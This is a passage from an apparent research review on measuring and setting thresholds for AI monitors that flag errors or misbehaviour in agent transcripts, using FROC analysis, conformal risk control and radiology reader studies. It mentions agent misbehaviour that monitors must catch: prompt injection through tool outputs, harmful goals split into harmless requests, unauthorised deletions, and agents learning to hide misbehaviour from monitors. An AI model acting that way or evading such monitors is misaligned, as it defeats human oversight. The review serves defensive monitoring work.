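*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces TELBench, a set of 1,000 logged runs by agents that search the web to answer difficult questions. Each run is divided into about 12 segments. A segment counts as an error if the agent commits to, or builds on, an unsupported claim that affects the answer. Monitors flag segments by number, and a flag is correct only if it exactly matches a segment labeled as an error.

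GPT-5.4 with a simple prompt found 30% of the erroneous segments in an average run, and 47% of its marks were correct. Wang and colleagues also built a tool called DRIFT, which lists the claims an agent makes, checks the evidence for each, and traces which later steps rely on them. With a Claude Sonnet model, DRIFT found 57% of erroneous segments with a precision of 65%. (These overall figures combine the published results for easy and hard runs.)

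Even so, it correctly identified the first error in only 24% of runs. That location matters most to someone who wants to repair the agent, because the mistake carries over into later segments.

Part of DRIFT's advantage might come from how the labels were made. Two language models first flagged possible errors, and experts then accepted, changed or added to them. Errors that language models miss are probably under-represented, which would make every monitor look better than it is.

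All 1,000 runs in TELBench contain an error, so it can't show how often a monitor would flag a run without one. The monitors also gave no ratings, and the researchers tested each one at a single threshold.

Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, report much higher scores on TRAIL's 148 agent traces, which have 841 labelled errors. They work at Deepchecks and tested the company's own framework, which examines each model call and tool call separately. Its "localization accuracy" was 82% on research tasks and 86% on software tasks. GPT-5.4, the model inside the framework, scored only 29% and 7% when it read each whole trace in one prompt.

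This measure is precision, the share of marks that match a true span. A monitor could score 100% by marking only the most obvious error in each trace. The comparison with GPT-5.4 is also uneven, because its scores leave out the 23% of software traces that were too long for it. Still, the gap is so large that splitting a trace into parts very likely helps. It is unclear how many of the 841 errors the framework found, or how many stray marks there were per trace.

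The framework's main scores run from 1 to 5, and a part of the trace fails if its score is below a set threshold. Madvil and colleagues could therefore have varied the threshold, but they report only one setting.

The three benchmarks in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* and the one in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) test localization only on failed runs. *CodeTracer* (2026) at least allows several relevant steps per run and reports precision and recall for them.

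*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests localization and detection on different runs. On 126 failed runs, the best localization method named the right step 45% of the time, compared with 12% for random choice. The best detection AUCs were 0.85 on 376 coding runs and 0.67 on 660 customer-service runs. No run has both scores, so the results don't measure how often a correct alarm points to the wrong place. *TrajAD* (2026) comes closer with a joint score that requires the exact step. Its preliminary experiments had produced artificially high localization scores of around 71.5%.

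### Code review

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes OpenAI's tests of AI critics of code. Contractors inserted bugs into code and then rated critiques of it from 1 to 7. They judged whether a critique caught a particular bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, and whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, trainers preferred the specialized critic's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases with naturally occurring bugs.

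A search procedure also let the critic write longer, more thorough critiques, and OpenAI could set how aggressively it looked for problems. This is an early case of researchers varying something close to a threshold. But the contractors rated each critique as a whole, so their ratings don't show how many stray complaints it contained.

Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) give enough detail in *OpenCodeReview* to calculate LLF and NLF. Most of them work at Alibaba, which developed the tool they tested. The test set has 200 pull requests with 1,505 review comments that experts verified. A monitor's comment counts as correct if a language model judges that it raises the same concern as a verified comment at the same place in the code. The table shows some of the results. Each monitor comment that matched no verified comment counts as a stray mark.

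| Model | Tool | True problems found (LLF) | Stray comments per pull request (NLF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenCodeReview | 20.0% | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 28.9% | 27.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OpenCodeReview | 11.7% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 12.7% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenCodeReview | 15.5% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 4.9% | 1.0 |

With Opus 4.6, Claude Code found 134 more problems than OpenCodeReview and made 4,957 more stray comments, or 37 for each extra problem. (The paper's text gives a lower total for Claude Code's comments, but the precision it states is consistent with the figure used here.) Li and colleagues conclude that their tool, OpenCodeReview, is better because its F1 is more than twice as high, but this pair alone doesn't show that, because Claude Code might just have a much lower threshold. If it reported only its most serious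 comments, it might do as well as OpenCodeReview.

The two results with Opus 4.8 are more informative because the tools found almost the same number of problems, but Claude Code made 3.5 times as many stray comments. OpenCodeReview is therefore better at separating real problems from harmless code, unless changing Claude Code's threshold could remove most of its stray comments while keeping nearly all the correct ones. With GPT-5.5, Codex made fewer stray comments but also found far fewer problems, which again leaves both explanations open.

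The counts of stray comments are probably too high for every tool. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) divides a monitor's comments into confirmed, plausible and fabricated ones. A plausible comment is factually correct and raises a reasonable concern that no human reviewer raised. Counting it as stray penalizes the monitor for finding something the reviewers missed. Reporting plausible and fabricated comments separately would avoid this.

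OpenAI's current reviewer is harder to compare with these tools. Trębacz and colleagues report that it reviews every internal pull request and that more than 80% of developers' reactions to its comments are positive. Those reactions don't cover the bugs it misses.

### Free-response analysis of text

A limited literature search found no published FROC or AFROC analysis of a monitor that reads text. The method has occasionally been useful outside medicine. For example, *Deep Learning Classification of 3.5 GHz Band Spectrograms* (2018) applies it to radio signals, and notes that FROC curves are less familiar than ROC curves because researchers have mainly used them in radiology. Statistical work on the method is also still closely tied to medicine. A study of medical-device software, for instance, prompted the new procedure in *A Unified Inference Method for FROC-type Curves and Related Summary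 Indices*.

Researchers who score text spans recognize the problem that free-response analysis solves, which is that nobody can list all the passages a monitor correctly left unmarked. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) avoids ordinary accuracy for this reason. It instead divides the number of correct marks by the total of correct marks, stray marks and missed spans. This score measures performance at only one threshold.

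Drawing an AFROC curve requires a rating for each mark and a set of clean documents, and few of the tests above have both.

| Test | Ratings on marks | Clean documents | What an evaluator could draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | Confidence from 0 to 100 | 130 | AFROC curve with at most one mark per solution |
| Huang and Lane | Only from classifiers that score each word | Yes | AFROC curves for those classifiers, single points for the rest |
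| Xu and colleagues | None | Yes | One point for each length of error list |
| Wang and colleagues | None | None in the benchmark | One FROC point per monitor |
| Madvil and colleagues | Scores from 1 to 5 | Not reported | FROC curve, if they released the scores |
| Li and colleagues | None | Not reported | One FROC point per tool |
| Zhao and colleagues | Depends on the method | None for localization | No AFROC curve |

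The physics study would be the easiest place to start, because its monitors rated every solution and the researchers have released their labels and analysis outputs. But each monitor could name only one step, so the curve would give no credit to a monitor whose second choice would have been the step with the error. It also wouldn't show how many more steps each monitor would have marked incorrectly if allowed.

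*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* provides data with a score for every step. Its monitor measures how unusual an agent's internal activations are at each step, compared with successful runs, and each run's overall score is its highest step score. The data include 64 successful runs, from which the false-alarm rate can be calculated. This monitor reads activations instead of text, and few of the failures have a verified location, but the same calculation would work for a language model that rated each step.

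Wang and colleagues labelled 2,790 runs and chose 1,000 for TELBench, leaving out about 900 that had no error. Running the monitors tested on TELBench on those clean runs would show how often they flag sound work. In the *OpenClawBench* test set, 391 of 2,646 runs are flawed and have their earliest harmful step labelled, and the rest are clean. But a single language model assigned those labels, so a monitor that made the same mistakes as that model would score too well.

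Asking a monitor to rate each mark adds only a few words to its output. Clean documents take more work, because someone has to read each one closely enough to be sure it contains no error.

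## Setting the operating point

After measuring a monitor's curve, an operator must pick a point on it by choosing the lowest rating at which the system reports a mark. The best choice depends on how common problems are, how harmful each kind of error is, and how many marks people can read.

### The cost of errors on whole documents

Suppose a false alarm costs C_FA and a miss costs C_miss. With base rate b, hit rate H and false-alarm rate FA, the average cost of errors per document is

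cost = (1 − b) · FA · C_FA + b · (1 − H) · C_miss.

Lowering the threshold slightly raises FA and H by small amounts, ΔFA and ΔH. This is worthwhile as long as the misses it prevents, worth b · ΔH · C_miss, outweigh the false alarms it adds, which cost (1 − b) · ΔFA · C_FA. At the best threshold the two are equal, so the slope of the ROC curve there is

ΔH/ΔFA = ((1 − b)/b) × (C_FA/C_miss).

A steep slope means a strict threshold, because the ROC curve is steepest at its left end.

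The US National Academies, in *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening*, derive this rule for medical tests and work through an example. Finding a disease early adds half a year of life, and a false positive takes away 0.05 years. If 10% of people have the disease, the best slope is 0.90, and the test should catch 80% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 17%. If only 1% have it and the benefit and harm stay the same, the best slope is 9.9, and the test should catch 42% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

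In the standard signal detection model, the slope at criterion c is e^(d'c), so the best criterion is

c = ln(slope)/d'.

Monitor X from the second section had a d' of 1.68 and a c of 0. With a base rate of 2%, that threshold is best only if a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm. If the two errors are equally bad, the best c is 2.3, and X would flag only 7% of flawed documents and fewer than one in 1,000 clean ones. Choosing the threshold with the highest Youden's J implicitly gives misses the same 49-fold weight, because J peaks where the slope of the ROC curve is 1.

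### The cost of errors on marks

For a span-flagging monitor, the errors are stray marks and missed spans. If s is the mean number of true spans per document, counting clean documents as well as flawed ones, the cost per document is

cost = C_stray · NLF + C_miss · s · (1 − LLF).

The same reasoning gives the best slope on the FROC curve:

ΔLLF/ΔNLF = C_stray/(C_miss · s).

The factor (1 − b) disappears because NLF counts stray marks on all documents. Under the same rule, a mark with probability p of being correct is worth reporting when p · C_miss is greater than (1 − p) · C_stray. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 stray marks, the operator should report any mark with at least about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct.

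The formula weights all stray marks equally and all misses equally. In practice, a second stray mark does little extra harm if someone has already opened the transcript. A missed span may also matter less if the monitor marked another problem nearby, since the reader might notice both.

Suppose a developer's agents produce 100,000 documents a day, and one in 1,000 contains a single true span. There are then 100 true spans a day, and s is 0.001. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 stray marks, the best slope is 1/(1,000 × 0.001) = 1.

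In the search model, the slope of the FROC curve at threshold ζ is

(ν/λ) · e^(μζ − μ²/2).

For monitor B from that section, which fails to detect many true spans but accurately scores those it detects, the slope is 1 at a ζ of 0.91. Its NLF is then 0.09 and its LLF 0.52, so it finds 52 of the 100 true spans and makes about 9,100 stray marks a day. Monitor A, which detects more but scores less accurately, reaches a slope of 1 at an NLF of 0.27, where it finds 59 true spans and makes about 27,200 stray marks. Counting both kinds of error, B's total is equivalent to 57,000 stray marks a day and A's to 68,000, compared with 100,000 for having no monitor.

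### When reviewers can read only so many marks

Few teams could read 9,100 marks a day. Suppose the reviewers can read 500. B's NLF then has to fall to about 0.0048, which gives 478 stray marks and 22 correct ones. With the same 500 marks, A finds only 5 true spans. The two monitors were almost level at an NLF of 0.25, so comparing them at that NLF would not help these reviewers choose between them.

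The operator can also use the budget to work out how bad a miss is assumed to be relative to a stray mark. At 500 marks a day, B would have to make about 57 more stray marks to find one more true span. The budget is therefore right if a miss is 57 times as bad as a stray mark. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the developer should pay for more reviewing.

The system can keep to such a budget by reporting the 500 highest-rated marks each day, or by using a fixed threshold that produces about 500 on an average day. Reporting the top 500 never overloads the reviewers, but they would get 500 marks even on a day when problems had become ten times as common. With a fixed threshold, they would see a sudden rise in problems as a sudden rise in marks.

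Sorting marks by rating alone may also waste some of the budget. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose sorting AI-written answers by

(risk of error × ease of correction × impact) / cost of review.

They tested this on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with a budget of 144 reviews. Sorting by risk alone left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed, and sorting by review value left 60.0%, the minimum possible with 144 reviews. But the queue sorted by risk contained about 43 errors that someone could correct directly from the evidence, while the queue sorted by review value contained about 102.

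No human reviewers took part, and the result depends on values that Park and colleagues assigned to each type of error. Their queue never reached answers that overstated the scope of a finding, because they had rated such errors hard to correct. It also left more error unreviewed than the risk-only queue when they weighted errors by severity. A safety monitor should probably give impact more weight than ease of correction, since an overseer needs to know about a serious problem even if nobody can fix it quickly.

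### Chakraborty's method for unknown costs

Makers of detection software for radiology often can't quantify how bad a miss is. According to *Optimal operating point on FROC*, an unfinished chapter of Chakraborty's textbook, they set the threshold separately for each site after asking its radiologists how many false marks they will accept. The chapter instead proposes choosing the threshold that maximizes the area under the wAFROC curve.

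This works because the area depends on where the monitor stops reporting and the straight line to (1, 1) begins. Reporting a few more marks increases the area while the curve is steeper than that line and reduces it once the curve is shallower.

Chakraborty compares thresholds that maximize the area under the wAFROC curve with thresholds that maximize J. In one example, the detector finds 86% of lesions and produces an average of 0.5 false candidates per case, with a μ of 2. Maximizing the area gives a threshold with an NLF of 0.30, an LLF of 0.85 and an area of 0.880. Maximizing J gives a stricter threshold, with an NLF of 0.11, an LLF of 0.77 and an area of 0.856. Chakraborty concludes that J makes the threshold too strict, but the comparison is circular because it judges the thresholds by the area that the first one was chosen to maximize.

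A more convincing example is a detector that finds only 18% of lesions. For this detector, J gives a laxer threshold than the wAFROC method does, because J counts a flagged diseased case as correct even when the mark is in the wrong place. With J's threshold, the wAFROC area is 0.473, less than the 0.5 that a detector would get by marking nothing.

The main weakness of the wAFROC method is that it doesn't avoid assumptions about cost. Under the search model with equal weights, the area is largest where the slope of the FROC curve equals 1 − LLF. Chakraborty's results fit this, since the slope at the first detector's best point is 0.15 and its LLF is 0.85. Combined with the cost rule, this means that the method treats a miss as costing

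1/(s · (1 − LLF))

stray marks. In the example with 100,000 documents, this comes to about 2,300 stray marks for B and 9,700 for A, although the harm from a missed problem doesn't depend on which monitor missed it. B would make about 15,000 stray marks a day and A about 95,000. The base rate doesn't affect the area, so the thresholds would be the same if half of all documents were flawed.

The method could supply a default setting for a tool whose users have very different needs. If an operator knows how many marks reviewers can read, that number is a better starting point.

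### Recall at low false-alarm rates

Recent tests of monitors often report recall at a false-alarm rate of 1% or 5%, which is the hit rate when the threshold is set to flag that share of clean documents. *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (2026) argues that recall at 1% reflects actual use better than AUC does, because auditors can review only a small share of harmless runs.

Recall at 5% and AUC can change by quite different amounts. In Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, a monitor read the reasoning of models that had answered medical questions, some after seeing a misleading hint. It rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that something other than the clinical evidence had steered the answer. Giving the monitor a description of what steered reasoning looks like raised recall at 5% from 18% to 41% for one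 model's reasoning, while AUC changed by at most 0.03. For another model's reasoning, recall rose from 46% to 78% and AUC from 0.89 to 0.95. Linzmayer and Elhadad wrote the description after studying the same data, so the gains might be smaller on new questions.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high. At 100,000 documents a day, it produces about 1,000 false alarms, twice as many as the reviewers in the example can read. The table shows the results of applying each rule to the two monitors.

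| Rule | B: stray marks a day | B: true spans found | A: stray marks a day | A: true spans found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest wAFROC area | 15,400 | 56% | 95,200 | 90% |
| Cost rule, with a miss worth 1,000 stray marks | 9,100 | 52% | 27,200 | 59% |
| 5% false alarms | 5,100 | 46% | 5,100 | 24% |
| 1% false alarms | 1,000 | 29% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 500 marks a day | 480 | 22% | 495 | 5% |

Recall at a low false-alarm rate still counts a flag in the wrong place as a catch. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured how much this matters for monitors that stop an agent at their first flag. In one part of the benchmark, a user splits a harmful goal into harmless-looking requests. The monitor gets full credit only if its first flag falls between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the action that completes the goal. At a false-alarm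 rate of up to 10%, most versions of the monitor caught 78–96% of the harmful runs, but they placed their first flag within that window in only 14–50% of all harmful runs.

Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Lowering the threshold can move the first flag earlier but never later, so it can raise recall while making the timing worse. A monitor that blocks an agent may therefore need a higher threshold than one that sends all its flags to a reviewer. Pramod and colleagues allowed a different threshold for each score, so a single threshold might not achieve both scores.

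### Severity cut-offs

If a monitor rates severity, its users can choose the cut-off. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gives this as one reason for using a scale from 1 to 10. In its *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models rated 2,904 coding sessions into which a language model had inserted failures, such as exposed passwords and unauthorised deletions. The reference ratings came from a more elaborate chain of models that was told which failure had been inserted.

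The same number meant different things from different models. In one session, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug ran a full production pipeline and changed live data. In another, an agent saved a website token that was public by design.

| Model | Production run (reference 8) | Public token (reference 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
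| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

With a cut-off of 7, GPT-5.4 would report only the production run, GPT-5.5 would report both sessions, and the other three would report neither. With a cut-off of 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would report the right one. No cut-off would separate the two sessions for Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5, because each model gave both the same rating. Two sessions are weak evidence of a model's general skill, but they show why an operator who switches models has to set the cut-off again.

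An operator who only wants to read the 50 worst sessions needs a model that ranks sessions well. An operator who uses a fixed cut-off also needs the ratings to have a stable meaning. Averaging the ratings of models from different companies improved both the ranking and the agreement with the reference ratings. It also produced fractional ratings, which allow more possible cut-offs. Averaging repeated runs of one model helped much less, because each run repeats that model's bias.

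Apollo Research cautions that models also produced the reference ratings, so a high score partly reflects agreement with other models. Its staff agreed with the reference in 99 of the 100 sessions they checked by hand. Only 45 sessions had a reference severity of 10, so the test provides little evidence about the top of the scale, where a strict operator might want to set the cut-off.

The cost rule needs a probability, which a severity rating does not provide. A certain but minor lapse and an unlikely catastrophe might both get a 5. If the monitor rated severity and probability separately, the operator could multiply them, which is closer to expected cost.

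OpenAI's internal monitoring illustrates the workload a severity cut-off can produce. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of coding runs over five months. About 1,000 runs, or at most one in 10,000, triggered moderate-severity alerts, which gave staff about seven alerts a day to review. None reached the highest severity level, and many came from staff deliberately testing the system. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, but employees could only report what they noticed.

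### Thresholds with a guarantee

The false-alarm rate measured on a test set may be lower than the true rate by chance, especially if someone chose the threshold using the same documents. Conformal risk control, a statistical method, accounts for this. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies it to monitors that score an output at every step and raise an alarm when any score crosses a threshold.

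The operator runs the monitor on n clean documents and counts how many it would flag at each threshold. To keep false alarms below a limit ε, the operator then chooses the most lenient threshold at which

(false alarms + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

With 999 clean documents and a limit of 1%, the threshold may produce at most nine false alarms on them. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the rating distribution, but it requires the calibration documents and new ones to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source and their order carries no information.

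This guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With 999 documents, the actual false-alarm rate will exceed 1% in almost half of those sets, usually by a small amount. A stricter version keeps the rate below the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%. In the example, it would allow four false alarms instead of nine.

Both versions need a minimum number of clean documents, n. For the average guarantee, 1/(n + 1) must be no larger than the limit, ε. For the stricter one, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the condition n ≥ ln δ/ln(1 − ε), where δ is the accepted chance of failure. This is because a threshold with a true false-alarm rate of ε would have a (1 − ε)ⁿ chance of producing no false alarms in n documents, and that chance must be at most δ.

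| Limit on false alarms | Clean documents, average guarantee | Clean documents, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.5% | 199 | 598 |

With the minimum number of clean calibration documents, the threshold has to be strict enough to flag none of them, so the monitor misses more targets. Gao calibrated a monitor that combines a model's internal activations with features of its input, using 69 clean inputs and a false-alarm limit of 5%. On the test set, the false-alarm rate was only 0.7%, and the monitor caught 64% of the targets, although its AUC was 0.96. More calibration data would have allowed a more lenient threshold.

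Coarse ratings can make the 10% limit unreachable. In one test by Pramod and colleagues, a malicious instruction arrived in a tool's output, and the agent either followed it or ignored it. One version of the monitor flagged at least 63% of the harmless runs at every threshold, so none could meet the limit. That version judged the content of messages instead of the agent's actions, and the malicious text appeared in both kinds of run.

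The guarantee also covers only the error the operator chose to control. On four sets of outputs, Schirmer and colleagues' monitors kept false alarms within the limit, but their hit rates varied widely. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the study, reports that with a 20% limit the method caught about 80% of one model's wrong mathematical solutions but only 32% of conversations in which people had drawn out harmful answers. A rival method that uses the whole history of ratings caught 54% of those conversations but raised alarms later.

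An operator can instead set the threshold to limit the miss rate, using calibration documents that contain flaws, and accept whatever false-alarm rate results. With 50 such documents and a 10% limit, the monitor may miss at most four of them at the chosen threshold. Schirmer and colleagues found that a low limit on misses led to many false alarms.

NLF itself is harder to control this way. The method requires a loss with an upper bound, as Kotte (2026) notes in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, but a document can have any number of stray marks. The operator could control the share of clean documents with at least one mark, or cap the number of marks per document.

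An overall guarantee can also hide failures in a small group. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, studied the separate fields of an agent's tool calls, such as the recipient and body of an email. Fields that determine where an action goes made up about 12% of the total. If all the violations fell in those fields, an overall limit of 1% would allow a violation rate of about 8% there. In one test with an overall limit of 10%, the overall violation rate was only 2.9%, but the system let through every attacked field of this kind.

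Rahman and colleagues solved this by setting a separate threshold for each kind of field, and an operator could do the same for each kind of document or problem. But each group then needs its own calibration data. Rahman and colleagues had at most 22 calibration examples of fields containing passwords or other credentials, too few to guarantee a 1% limit, so they had to pool these with other high-risk fields.

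### When the data change

The guarantee no longer holds when new documents differ from the calibration set. Gao tested this with AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which an agent receives malicious instructions through its tools. Gao calibrated the thresholds on 100 cases to keep the false-alarm rate below 10% with 95% confidence, then tested them on different tasks from the same benchmark. The false-alarm rates there were between 18.7% and 20.0%. If the two sets had been alike, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or more would have been about 0.2%.

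Another version of the monitor, with an AUC of 0.92 over single attempts, caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. Gao counted a false alarm if any safe attempt in a set of up to ten set off the monitor, so the rates would differ for an agent that tries each task once.

Thresholds fail more badly when the data changes more. Kotte used one data set to calibrate thresholds for letting a model's answers through, then applied them to another. The error rate exceeded its target in 14 of 16 transfers. Adjusting the threshold after each answer also failed in 14, although it helped when the data changed gradually. In these transfers, the model's error rate on the new data was above the target before any filtering. A separate test, which used the true outcome of every answer, did not certify any of the 16, so an operator with that much feedback would at least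 have known about the problem.

For an AI monitor, the change might be a new agent model, a new kind of task or longer transcripts, which give the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. If an agent instead learns to hide its misbehaviour, the clean documents stay the same, so the limit on false alarms still holds. But the hit rate falls, and counting alarms does not reveal the drop.

### A procedure for choosing and checking a threshold

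1. **Set the limit before looking at any results.** Decide how many marks reviewers can read in a day and roughly what a miss costs, then check that the aim is possible. Kotte shows that if a share b of outputs is bad and at most a share α of those let through may be bad, the system must hold back at least (b − α)/(1 − α) of them. With a base rate of 2% and a target of 0.5%, even a perfect monitor would have to hold back 1.5% of documents. If reviewers can read only 1%, the target is out of reach.

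2. **Collect a calibration set from real traffic.** Keep all documents from the same task or code repository together, so that none of them appears in both the calibration set and the later check. When problems are rare, nobody has to read every document closely. With 999 documents and a limit of 1%, the threshold depends only on the ten or so highest-rated clean ones, so a person can concentrate on checking those.

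3. **Choose the threshold and freeze everything.** For a limit on the false-alarm rate, use the conformal rule. For a limit on marks per day, count how many marks the monitor makes on ordinary traffic at each rating, which requires no labels at all. Then keep the model, prompt, matching rule and threshold unchanged.

4. **Check the threshold once on documents that played no part in choosing it.** Pramod and colleagues found that fixing one model's thresholds on separate data lowered its share of well-timed flags by about 0.12 on average. The check needs to be large when the limit is low. At B's NLF of 0.0048, 1,000 documents would contain about five stray marks, which is too few to measure the rate. With 10,000 there would be about 48, and a 95% interval would run from 35 to 64. Measuring LLF takes flawed documents, and 100 true spans of which B found 22 would give an interval of roughly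 15% to 31%.

5. **Measure again after every change and at regular intervals.** A new agent, monitor or prompt calls for a new calibration set. Between changes, the number of marks per day is a cheap warning sign, but a rise could mean more problems or more false alarms, and only labels can show which. Misses are harder to track. If one document in 1,000 is flawed, someone would have to read about 1,000 random documents to find a single problem. Inserting known problems into real transcripts, as Apollo Research did, is much cheaper, though they may be easier to spot than natural ones.

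If the rates have changed, the remedy depends on which ones rose. When both NLF and LLF have risen, the monitor is probably flagging spans more readily, and a stricter threshold may restore the old operating point. When only NLF has risen, the new documents probably contain more harmless passages that look suspicious. A stricter threshold would then bring the workload back down but miss more true spans, so the operator would need a better monitor or more reviewers to find as many as before.

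## How human reviewers respond to a monitor's marks

A marked problem does no good until a person recognises it. The reviewer is therefore a second detector, with their own discriminability and threshold.

### Two detectors in sequence

Suppose a batch of transcripts contains 100 true spans and the monitor marks 60 of them. A reviewer who checks only marked passages and confirms 90% of the correct marks will find 54 true spans (0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54), and even a perfect reviewer could find no more than 60 this way.

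A reviewer who also reads the unmarked text can find some of the other 40. Let L be the monitor's LLF, a the share of correct marks that the reviewer confirms, and u the share of unmarked true spans that the reviewer finds. The share found is then

L·a + (1 − L)·u.

If u is 30%, the reviewer adds 12 true spans, for a total of 66. If the marks make the reviewer read the unmarked text less carefully and u drops to 10%, the total is 58.

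The value of a has to come from passages that the monitor marked. A reviewer's hit rate on all true spans is a poor substitute, because problems that are obvious to the monitor are often obvious to people too. Figures from *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use*, a study led by radiologists at Keio University, show how large the difference can be. Twelve doctors looked for 65 lesions in 200 chest X-rays, first alone and then with the software's marks, which gave 780 chances to find a lesion. The published totals imply these results, assuming that the doctors kept every lesion they had already found:

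| | Lesions the software marked | Lesions it missed | All lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found without marks | 507 of 624 (81%) | 54 of 156 (35%) | 561 of 780 (72%) |
| Found after seeing the marks | 585 of 624 (94%) | 54 of 156 (35%) | 639 of 780 (82%) |

If the doctors had checked only the marked areas, they would have found 585 of 780 (75%), hardly more than the 72% they found without software. Most of the benefit came from combining the marks with a full reading.

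Human and machine errors overlap less in some tasks. In *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, Lewis, Wells and colleagues (2026) gave 30 mammograms to 35 readers and an AI model. The model did badly on seven and most readers failed on six, but only one mammogram was in both groups. Chance alone would give an average overlap of 1.4, so the errors look independent, but 30 images are too few to be sure.

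### Reader studies with computer marks

In the Keio study, the average wAFROC area rose from 0.746 to 0.810 with the marks, and most of the gain went to less experienced doctors. The doctors accepted only 78 of the 117 correct marks on lesions they had missed. Inexperienced and experienced doctors accepted nearly the same share (67% and 66%), but the inexperienced doctors gained more because they had missed more lesions that the software could find. Together, the two groups accepted 74% of these marks on distinct lesions but only 55% on obscure ones, so the marks helped less with lesions that were harder to see.

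*The diagnostic performance and clinical value of deep learning-based nodule detection system* (You, Park and colleagues, 2023) tested eight readers on 300 chest X-rays, 200 of which contained nodules. The readers saw every image without marks, then again with marks at least four weeks later. The table gives this study's areas from JAFROC, a method for analysing AFROC-type areas, and the Keio study's wAFROC areas.

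| Study | Readers | Area without marks | Area with marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keio | Under six years' experience | 0.680 | 0.779 |
| Keio | Six years or more | 0.811 | 0.841 (not significant) |
| You and colleagues | Radiology residents | 0.806 | 0.862 |
| You and colleagues | Thoracic radiologists | 0.895 | 0.932 |
| You and colleagues | Other radiologists | 0.850 | 0.860 (not significant) |

Marks don't always help reviewers find more. In *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI* (Yoon, Kang and colleagues, 2026), six radiologists looked for liver lesions in CT scans of 277 patients with colorectal cancer. When asked to report every lesion, they found 61% both with and without the AI software. (The paper calls this share a free-response figure of merit.) With the software, the three senior radiologists improved from 58% to 60%, while the three juniors fell from 65%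 to 62%. The software helped little because it found only 54% of the lesions on its own, and just 17% of those under 5 mm. It did cut the median reading time from 38 to 30 seconds.

The software helped the same radiologists slightly when they had to report only suspected metastases. They correctly identified 66.8% of metastases with it and 62.5% without it.

### Better discrimination or a lower threshold

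In the study by You and colleagues, the residents' LLF rose from 57% to 66% in the parts of the lung where nodules are hardest to see, while their stray marks over all images fell from 0.19 to 0.12 per image. A lower threshold can't explain both changes, which suggests that the residents became better at telling nodules from harmless features. Practice could account for some of the improvement, because the session with marks always came second.

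Yoon and colleagues' metastasis results also suggest a small gain in discriminability. The radiologists mistook about 10% of other lesions for metastases both with and without the software, so d' rose from about 1.58 to 1.70 and c barely changed.

False marks can still make a reader more suspicious of the marked place. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers rated 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI had marked a harmless feature, the share of scans rated unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers and from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers. It stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

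A monitor's marks can reasonably have some influence on reviewers. If a monitor is usually right, its mark is evidence, so a reviewer should need less further evidence to agree with it. Reviewers make a mistake when they give a mark more weight than the monitor's precision justifies.

### Attention to unmarked passages

The Keio study couldn't show whether marks draw attention away from other areas, because the doctors had already searched each image before they saw any marks. According to the paper, readers who see the marks from the start might overlook lesions the software missed. Without the marks, at least one doctor had found 12 of the 13 lesions the software missed.

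Eye tracking suggests this danger is real. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, to see how incorrect AI suggestions affected them. According to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, the readers' median hit rate fell by 32 percentage points when the AI missed a cancer, and fixation rates fell too. A stricter threshold alone would not explain the drop in fixation rates. In the search model, ν had probably fallen, meaning the readers were noticing fewer of the cancers.

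The doctors in the Keio study found 35% of the unmarked lesions themselves, and a similar fall would have eliminated nearly all of those detections. Showing the marks only after a first full reading should reduce this risk, but it takes longer. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* describes an earlier experiment by Kunar in which the timing of the marks affected how people searched.

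### When reviewers overrule correct marks

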